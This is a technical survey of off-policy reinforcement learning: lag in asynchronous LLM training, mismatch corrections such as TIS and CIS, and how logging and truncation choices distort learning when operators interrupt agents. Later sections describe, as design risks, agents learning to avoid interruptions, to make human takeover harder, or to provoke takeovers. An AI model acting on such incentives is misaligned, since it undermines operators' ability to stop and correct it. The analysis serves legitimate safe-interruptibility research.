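A language model's answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and their lengths vary a lot. If every update needs fresh data, many processors sit idle while the longest answer finishes. The common workaround, as in ordinary PPO, is to make many updates from one large batch. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. With 8 or 16 updates per batch, the model learned equally well from a given number of answers. With 32 it learned more slowly and less steadily, and with 64 training diverged.

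Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, put generation and training on separate processors, so that neither has to wait for the other:

1. Generation workers keep writing answers, and a controller stores each one with its reward.
2. Once there are enough answers for a batch, the trainer takes the oldest ones, updates the policy and never uses them again.
3. The workers load the new weights.
4. The controller holds back new prompts if their answers would be too many versions old when the trainer reached them.

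Suppose a batch holds 512 answers, the limit is 4 versions, and the trainer has reached version 10. The controller then caps the number of answers the workers have started since training began at 15 × 512 = 7,680.

For the lag that remains, AReaL uses the decoupled objective and clips around the policy from just before the current training step. Fu and colleagues tested both measures on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems:

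| Maximum lag, in versions | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the decoupled objective, a lag of up to 8 versions barely hurts performance. Training took 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 for a version of the same system that waits for every answer. The results for ordinary PPO are harder to interpret. With a lag limit of 4, the model scored below the 29.3 it had before training, yet it did better with older data. That probably reflects instability in these runs more than anything special about a lag of 4.

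How much damage a given lag does also depends on how far the policy moves at each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, together with the number of updates between weight transfers to the generator. They used plain GRPO with no extra correction for lag. Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters gave identical results. The table shows how many updates passed before the reward collapsed:

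| Updates between transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Multiplying the interval by the learning rate separates the two groups. Runs with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less were stable, and runs at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed, so doubling the interval means roughly halving the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the interval made no difference to the timing. (The times are coarse, because Song and colleagues dated each collapse to a weight transfer.)

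A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. With 32 updates between transfers, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁷, but at 8 × 10⁻⁸ it was still stable after about 1,400.

The threshold doesn't hold in other set-ups. Piché and colleagues' run with 32 updates per batch used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Its product was therefore ten times the one that made the Llama models collapse, but the run did not diverge. It used a different model, batches of 1,024 answers and capped importance ratios.

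Lag also comes from both the time the model takes to write an answer and the time the answer then waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) scores answers on both. The score penalises waiting time in full but adjusts the penalty for writing time according to how far the policy has drifted on the text so far. Filtering answers by this score improved results on maths problems and kept most of the speed of asynchronous training.

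### Answers with several authors

In AReaL, new weights reach the workers while many answers are unfinished. The workers stop generating and discard the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. They recompute it with the new weights and continue from the same token. Compared with waiting for the longest answer to finish, this increased generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

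Fu and colleagues call this interruptible generation. One version of the model starts the answer and another finishes it, so the process is closer to a self-change than to an interruption in which an operator replaces the model's choices.

PipelineRL makes the same kind of switch after every update, and saves more time by keeping the old KV cache. The earliest tokens of a long answer are the most out of date, and some were about 50 updates old when the trainer used them. PipelineRL still reached the same rewards about twice as fast as training with 32 updates per batch, because it generated answers about twice as fast.

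To measure how far the data had drifted from the current policy, Piché and colleagues used the effective sample size:

(sum of importance ratios)² / (number of samples × sum of squared ratios)

This measure is 1 when every ratio is 1. Four samples with ratios of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give 16 / (4 × 7) = 0.57, so they are equivalent to about 2.3 samples from the current policy. By this measure, PipelineRL stayed about as close to on-policy as training with 8 updates per batch, even though its oldest tokens were much older. This is probably because most of its tokens were recent.

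Ordinary PPO assumes that a single old policy generated the whole answer. Fu and colleagues prove that generating an answer with several successive versions of the policy is equivalent to generating it with one behaviour policy. The state includes all the text so far, and therefore the position in the answer, so a single policy can match version 5 for the first thousand tokens and version 6 after that. Each token's probability ratio is correct if its denominator comes from the version that generated that token.

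The reward for the first part of a solution, unlike the ratios for its tokens, depends on which version of the model writes the rest. Suppose version 5 writes the first half of a solution. From there, version 5 would reach the right answer 50% of the time and version 6 would reach it 80% of the time. The first half therefore earns an average reward of 0.5 if version 5 continues and 0.8 if version 6 takes over. The higher figure is what the newer policy would achieve from that point. Switching versions partway through can thus make the reward more up to date, which a token's own ratio cannot do.

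Developers have used such switches in large training runs. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes discarding any answer written by more than a set number of model versions. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that avoids mixed answers because each generator finishes its current small batch before loading new weights. The system uses unmodified GRPO and keeps the lag small.

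### Same weights, different probabilities

Training can be off-policy even with no lag. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most systems generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Given the same weights and the same text, the two programs can assign a token different probabilities, in extreme cases 1 in one program and 0 in the other. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly, and these differences build up from layer to layer. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which ones are used.

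The usual remedy is truncated importance sampling (TIS). When the generator picks a token, it records the probability it used, say 0.2. The trainer computes its own probability for that token under the same weights, say 0.3. The algorithm then multiplies the token's contribution to the PPO update by the ratio of the two, 1.5. If the ratio is above a cap, such as 2, the algorithm uses the cap instead.

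Putting the generator's 0.2 straight into the denominator of PPO's own ratio would be simpler, but the ratio would then start at 1.5 and the clip could remove the token immediately, as it does in the corridor when interruptions are frequent. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, compared such variants on a small model, and only TIS worked consistently. With a 32-billion-parameter model, TIS let them generate answers with faster 8-bit arithmetic and no loss of performance. It made little difference in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the two programs agreed more closely. The largest disagreements occurred in long answers.

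*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the harm from mismatch by using a generator that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. In a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with an ordinary generator but reached 0.753 with the matched one. The runs differed only in the generator. When the researchers trained a smaller model with GRPO, the reward stayed around 0.93 with the matched generator. With an ordinary one, it fell almost to zero when PPO's denominator came from the trainer, and to about 0.4 when it came from the generator. TIS, combined with a rule that rejects answers with too much total disagreement, closely followed the matched run.

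In the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), these corrections sometimes delayed the collapse of training without preventing it. The paper proposes lowering the learning rate on a schedule as a remedy.

### One ratio per answer

TIS gives each token its own ratio. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that such a ratio corrects for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for how often the model would have written that text. To correct for that too, the algorithm would have to multiply the ratios of all the tokens, as full importance sampling does in the corridor.

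Over a long answer the product becomes useless, as *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) also describes. If the current policy is 1% more likely to pick each of 1,000 tokens than the policy that generated them, the product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and if it is 1% less likely, the product is about 1/23,000.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a method from 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer: the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product, which gives 1.01 in the first case above. PPO's clip then keeps or drops the answer as a whole. The mean is far more stable than the product, but it no longer weights answers by how likely the current policy is to write them. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that even without such shortcuts, token and sequence ratios give unbiased estimates of different quantities.

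Yu and colleagues compared several corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. They also proposed their own, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), whose cap depends on the token's probability p:

cap = 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

CIS sets different caps for likely and unlikely tokens because the same disagreement between trainer and generator produces very different ratios for them. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are three times the generator's. If the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.9, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's is 1.2. If it gives 0.1, the ratio is 2.8. A fixed cap of 2 would trim only the unlikely token's ratio. The caps under CIS are 1.23 and 3.07, so it trims neither.

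The scores are average percentages on five maths benchmarks, over three runs for each trained model:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token ratios | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Capped product over the answer | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
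| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS scored highest on all three models, but no other method consistently came second. GSPO did better than TIS on two models, but training with it did not improve the third. For the two smaller models, the improvement from TIS was within the variation between runs. Small changes to a correction can also greatly lower a model's score. When Yu and colleagues added a lower limit that raised very small ratios, the first model's score with CIS dropped from 34.78 to 6.01.

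### A task stopped halfway

Each of these ratios compares the probabilities that two versions or copies of the same model assign to its tokens. The ratios multiply an advantage that comes from the final reward, which reflects everything that happened during the task, including anything a person did.

Consider an agent that has to free up space on a company's server. It can move old records to an archive, which takes 20 commands and always works, or delete temporary files, which takes two commands and works three times out of four. In a group of eight attempts, four use each method. An administrator stops two of the archive attempts after the tenth command. The checker finds too little free space and gives them a reward of 0. GRPO's average advantages are:

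| | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| The administrator stops two archive attempts | −0.26 | +0.26 |

The stops reverse the preference, as they do at the corridor's junction under PPO. Each stopped attempt has an advantage of −1.29, and that penalty applies to all ten of its commands, even if they match the commands in the successful attempts.

Correcting for lag doesn't help. If the current version is 10% more likely than the old one to choose a certain command, the ratio is 1.1 and the penalty becomes −1.42. A ratio is never negative, so it can shrink or enlarge a penalty but cannot turn it into a reward. A ratio for the whole answer has the same limitation, because the administrator's decision is not one of the model's tokens and so never enters the calculation. As in the corridor, removing the decision's influence would require a ratio that includes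 the administrator's probability of letting an attempt continue.

A limit on the number of versions per answer could make matters worse. Suppose new weights arrive after every four commands and the trainer discards any attempt that involves more than four versions. A full archive attempt involves five, so the trainer discards it, but an attempt that the administrator stops after ten commands involves only three and stays in the data. Every archive attempt the model learns from is then a failure, even though the method always works when nobody stops it.

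## Does it matter how an interruption is recorded?

The corridor calculations so far assume that the log contains the executed action, but software doesn't always record it. An override often happens in a separate program between the agent and the robot, so the agent's code may store the action it sent instead of the one the robot carried out. Engineers also have to decide whether an interruption counts as the end of an episode and whether to keep the interrupted data. These choices can make even one-step Q-learning sensitive to interruptions.

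### Chosen or executed action

Suppose the operator stops the agent 2% of the time in each corridor state, but the log records the action the agent chose instead of the one it executed. After each stop, the log shows that the agent went on and the episode ended with no reward, as if the floor had given way. One-step Q-learning therefore gives "go on" in state 30 a value of 0.98 instead of 1, and it values entering the corridor at 0.545, as SARSA does when the log records executed actions. The maximum in Q-learning's target no longer removes the effect of the stops, because they don't appear in the data as an action the agent could decline.

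Changing the algorithm doesn't help either. Once exploration has faded, virtual SARSA, Expected SARSA, tree backup, Retrace and V-trace all value entering at 0.545. So does 3-step Q-learning, although its value was 0.668 when the log held executed actions. A wrong action in the log misleads all of these methods, while a wrong probability misleads only some of those that use ratios.

Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can choose which action to record in each situation, so that one algorithm behaves well in both the off-switch grid and the whisky grid. Q-learning leaves the off-switch alone if the log records the executed action when the operator intervenes, and it learns that drinking is harmful if the log records the chosen action when the whisky causes random moves.

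The same combination is possible in the corridor. Suppose a motor fault stops the agent in 1% of the states where the operator doesn't. If the software logs the executed action when the operator stops the agent and the chosen action when a fault does, Q-learning assigns entering the corridor a value of 0.99³⁰ = 0.740, however often the operator intervenes. This requires the software to distinguish the operator's stops from faults.

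This method works only if the chance of a replacement depends on the agent's policy in the current state and not on what the agent would do in other states. The supervisor in the simulation-oversight experiment broke this condition, and no fixed rule for how the environment responds to actions can describe that supervisor's decisions.

### Finished or cut short

An episode can end because the task is over or because something outside the task stopped it. The difference matters to any algorithm that bootstraps. If the task is over, no more reward can follow, so the target contains only the last reward. If something merely cut the episode short, the target should include an estimate of what would have followed:

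finished: R

cut short: R + γ · maxₐ Q(S′, a)

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies this for time limits, which engineers often impose during training so that the agent restarts from varied situations. The paper recommends the second target whenever something outside the environment ends the episode. An operator's stop is one such case.

Suppose the log contains the chosen action and the operator stops the agent in state 15. The agent is still in state 15 afterwards, so that is the S′ in the target. If V(s) is the highest action value in state s, then

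V(15) = 0.98 × V(16) + 0.02 × V(15)

which gives V(15) = V(16). The same holds in every other state, so entering is worth 1.00 again. With a discount of 0.99, each stop counts as a delay of one step, and the operator lowers the value of entering by only about 0.6%. The second target also works for 3-step Q-learning, much as it did for PPO, because the recorded part of the return ends where the operator stepped in.

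Much reinforcement learning software has ignored the distinction. Gym, a widely used library of test environments, used to return a single "done" flag at the end of an episode and put the reason in a separate field that many programmers never read. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly. Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, now return separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because nobody would then have noticed the mistake.

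Pardo and colleagues used a small grid to show how the wrong target can distort what an agent learns. One corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move has a reward of −1, and each episode lasts at most three steps. From a cell two moves away from the larger prize, the true value is −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.5. An agent that treats running out of time as the end of the task gets a target of −1 on a third of its visits, so it values the cell at 31.3. It learns to head for whichever prize is nearer, while an agent with the corrected target heads for the larger one. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained with PPO and the corrected target in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

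Pardo and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which larger replay buffers badly slowed Q-learning. With the corrected target, buffer size hardly mattered. They explain that the chance of running out of time in a given state depends on how the agent behaves, so old time-outs in the buffer become misleading as the agent improves. The same should apply to recorded interruptions when an operator steps in less often as a robot gets better.

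The flag has to match the logged action. If the log contains the executed "stop" but marks the episode as cut short, then with a discount of 0.99, the target for "stop" is 0.99 times the value of continuing. Stopping then looks almost as good as continuing, and a small error in a neural network could make the agent stop on its own.

Bootstrapping also can't replace missing data. If the operator always stops the agent in state 15, the target for "go on" there depends only on the current estimates for state 15. The value then shrinks towards zero with a discount of 0.99, and stays at its initial value without a discount.

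The problem is more serious if the operator always halts a robot just before a drop. The robot never falls, so nothing in its data lowers the value of the states near the edge, and it may walk off once the operator has gone. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. Truncation is right when the size of the laboratory sets the boundary, but a designer may want crossing a boundary in front of a drop to count as a failure.

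### The cart-pole experiment

Möhn tested how interruptions affect learning in cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. In the interrupted version, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of centre. Möhn trained Sarsa(λ), which is SARSA with λ-returns, and Q-learning on both versions, for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes each. To keep the comparison fair, he ignored everything that happened in the uninterrupted version after the cart passed that limit.

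| | Average position, uninterrupted | Average position, interrupted | Spread, uninterrupted | Spread, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |

With interruptions, both agents stayed further to the left, away from the line, and moved around less. The shift was larger for Q-learning, the algorithm that is supposed to ignore interruptions.

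This doesn't contradict the theory. The theorems require interruptions that replace the agent's action and involve some randomness, but the interruptions in this experiment didn't replace actions and happened every time. Cart-pole gives a reward for every step the pole stays up, so an agent can lose hundreds of points if an episode ends early. If the code treated each interruption as the end of the task, as a lot of code did at the time, Q-learning would count crossing the line at 1.0 as losing all later reward, and it should learn to stay away from the line.

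The evidence for the shift itself is weak. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the cart's position, not a measure of how uncertain the averages are. An earlier version of the experiment gave quite different numbers on every run, and two people, including Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, found flaws in the experiment's method. Möhn drew no firm conclusion from the new version. He asked whether the results had stabilised and whether the uninterrupted runs were a good baseline, and he said his program might contain errors.

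### Throwing the data away

Deleting every interrupted episode seems like a simple way to avoid these decisions. It works in the corridor because every remaining trip ends with a reward of 1, but it discards 45.5% of the data.

The wet corridor in the discussion of PPO showed that deletion causes bias when the operator stops mostly bad trips. It can also do so when the operator intervenes completely at random. Suppose half of a robot's attempts succeed after 10 steps and the other half fail after 50, and the operator has a 2% chance of stopping the robot at each step. The short attempts escape interruption 81.7% of the time and the long ones only 36.4% of the time. Among the surviving attempts, the success rate is

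0.817 / (0.817 + 0.364) = 69%

instead of 50%, because long attempts give the operator more chances to intervene.

Deleting single steps is safer, but how safe depends on what triggers the interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deleting interrupted steps causes no bias if, given the state and the actions, the interruption does not depend on what happens next. They also note that if the log drops every step that leads to a particular state, the agent learns that it can never end up there. Suppose crossing a wet floor takes a robot to safety 80% of the time, for a reward of 1, and to a ledge 20% of the time, for a reward of −10. Crossing is worth −1.2 on average. If the operator steps in each time the robot reaches the ledge, and the software deletes the step that took it there, crossing appears to be worth 1.

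Developers of language models face a similar choice when an answer reaches the maximum length before the model has finished. DAPO, a 2025 training method based on GRPO, includes an option to leave such answers out of the update, since counting them as wrong would penalise sound reasoning for being long. Leaving them out can mislead as well. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a quick method that is right 70% of the time or by a careful one that runs out of space on half of its attempts. When the careful method finishes, it is right 90% of the time. The best way to treat the unfinished answers depends on how they would have turned out:

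| If unfinished careful answers would have been right | True success rate | Unfinished counted as wrong | Unfinished left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 55% | 45% | 90% |
| 80% of the time | 85% | 45% | 90% |

The quick method is better in the first case, which leaving out the unfinished answers hides, and the careful method is better in the second, which counting those answers as wrong hides. Bootstrapping would avoid both errors if the value estimates were good, but GRPO has no value network to produce them.

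### Interruptions to other agents

Logging the executed action works only for the agent's own actions. When several agents learn at the same time, an operator who overrides one of them also changes the rewards of the others, as when Adam's braking changed the rewards of Bob's tailgating car.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning does not solve this if each agent records only its own actions. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward only if their choices match. Suppose instead that each agent gets 1 if both choose 0, and 0.8 if both choose 1. The agents have settled on 0 when an operator starts forcing the second agent to choose 1 in 60% of rounds. For the first agent, choosing 0 is now worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and choosing 1 is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so it switches to 1. After that, 1 is also the better choice for the second agent. If the operator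 then leaves and neither agent explores any more, both keep choosing 1 and getting a reward of 0.8.

One remedy is for each agent to record everyone's actions and learn a value for each combination. The entry for "both choose 0" is then always 1, whoever made the choice. But the table grows quickly. With four agents and five actions each, every agent needs 625 entries per state instead of five. An agent also can't always see what the others did.

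The other remedy is to delete the interrupted steps, but then every agent must be told after each step whether anyone was interrupted. In the game, the first agent would keep only the rounds in which the second chose freely, so 0 would still be worth 1. In the driving example, Bob's car would no longer learn from the steps on which Adam took over, so it would gain nothing from preventing him. The more agents there are, the more data is lost. If an operator interrupts each agent independently in 2% of steps, a group of 10 keeps about 82% of its data and a group of 100 keeps about 13%.

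### Robots that people take over

Many researchers now train robots with a person standing by to take over. Unlike the corridor's stops, these interventions usually help, so a learner that counts them may come to value situations where it gets help.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests HIL-SERL, a widely used system of this kind, on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. When a person takes over with a 3D mouse, their action replaces the robot's. The system stores the human's steps in both a demonstration buffer and a buffer of all experience, but stores the robot's own steps only in the second. It draws half of each training batch from each buffer, so the human's steps make up a larger share of the training data than of the experience collected.

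HIL-SERL logs the executed action and, like SAC, computes its one-step target using a next action drawn from the robot's current policy. If the values were stored in a table and learned from enough data, they would not depend on how often people intervene. Yet its developers warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because this inflates the value estimates, especially early in training. This probably happens because the data from the moment of takeover contain the human's action but not the one the robot would have taken, so the network has to estimate the value of the robot's action, and the human's success raises that estimate.

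Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, go further and train the value network on complete recorded returns, so that whatever the human did later counts in full. To see the risk, suppose a robot that grasps a plug carefully can insert it half of the time, while one that grasps it carelessly succeeds only 20% of the time. A person takes over after half of the careless grasps and always succeeds. The average recorded return for a careless grasp is

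0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

which beats the careful grasp's 0.5. The robot would learn to be careless because someone rescues it.

In practice, Wang and Wang's robot inserted a USB plug without help on 99% of attempts after 30 minutes of training, whereas HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach its best result. People probably intervene less as a robot improves, which would limit the bias. Besides using complete returns, Wang and Wang changed how the robot's policy learns. They had not yet tested the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much of the speed came from complete returns.

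Other researchers treat a takeover as evidence that the robot had just made a mistake. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) base the reward only on takeovers, giving −1 to the step before each one and 0 to every other step. They argue that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car can learn to avoid such situations even though the driver isn't showing it how to drive. On average, RLIF did two to three times as well as the best method that imitated the corrections.

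No choice of learning target makes an agent ignore interruptions that are part of its reward. In the corridor, RLIF would not use the rewards of 0.8 and 1, and even one-step Q-learning would take the detour, however rarely the operator intervened. RLIF relies on people intervening mostly when the robot does something wrong. A robot would also get the same reward whether it avoided takeovers by working well or by making it harder for people to take over.

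Several systems from 2026 combine the task's reward with a milder penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, compare the value network's estimates for the human's action and the robot's action at the moment of takeover. If the robot's action has the higher estimate, say 0.7 against 0.5, their method subtracts up to 0.2 from the targets for the faulty steps that led to the takeover. Across five tasks, their method succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and humans controlled 32.3% of the steps rather than 47.1%. *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the timing of interventions to adjust the reward.

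*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the most detailed records. It flags whether the human or the robot controlled each step, treats step limits as truncation, and saves up to ten of the robot's own actions before each takeover. It then trains the value network to rank those actions below a reference action learned from successful human examples. On five tasks, the robot reached a 90% success rate within 18 to 63 minutes of training.

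A bonus for human-controlled steps has the opposite problem, because the robot might learn to provoke takeovers. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, give such a bonus to encourage the robot to explore what people show it, and prevent this side effect with two value networks. One learns from the task's reward alone. The other adds the bonus, but takes its estimate of the next state from the first:

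R + bonus + γ · Q_task(S′, A′), with A′ drawn from the robot's policy

The bonus therefore raises the value of the human's correction but not of the mistake before it. With a single network and a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 could raise the mistake's value by up to 0.99 once the robot had learned to copy the correction.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also recorded when people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps of data. They tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than after a single bad action. The corridor's operator, who stops the agent at random, and any rule that depends only on the current state are therefore poor models of these people.

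Suppose a person steps in when a robot has been stuck for some time. If the log records the executed actions, the reason for stepping in makes no difference to one-step Q-learning, because the learning target doesn't depend on it. The reason does matter if the log records the action the robot chose, because the environment's apparent response to that action then depends on how long the robot has been stuck. It also matters if the engineers delete interrupted episodes, because most of those will be episodes that were going badly.
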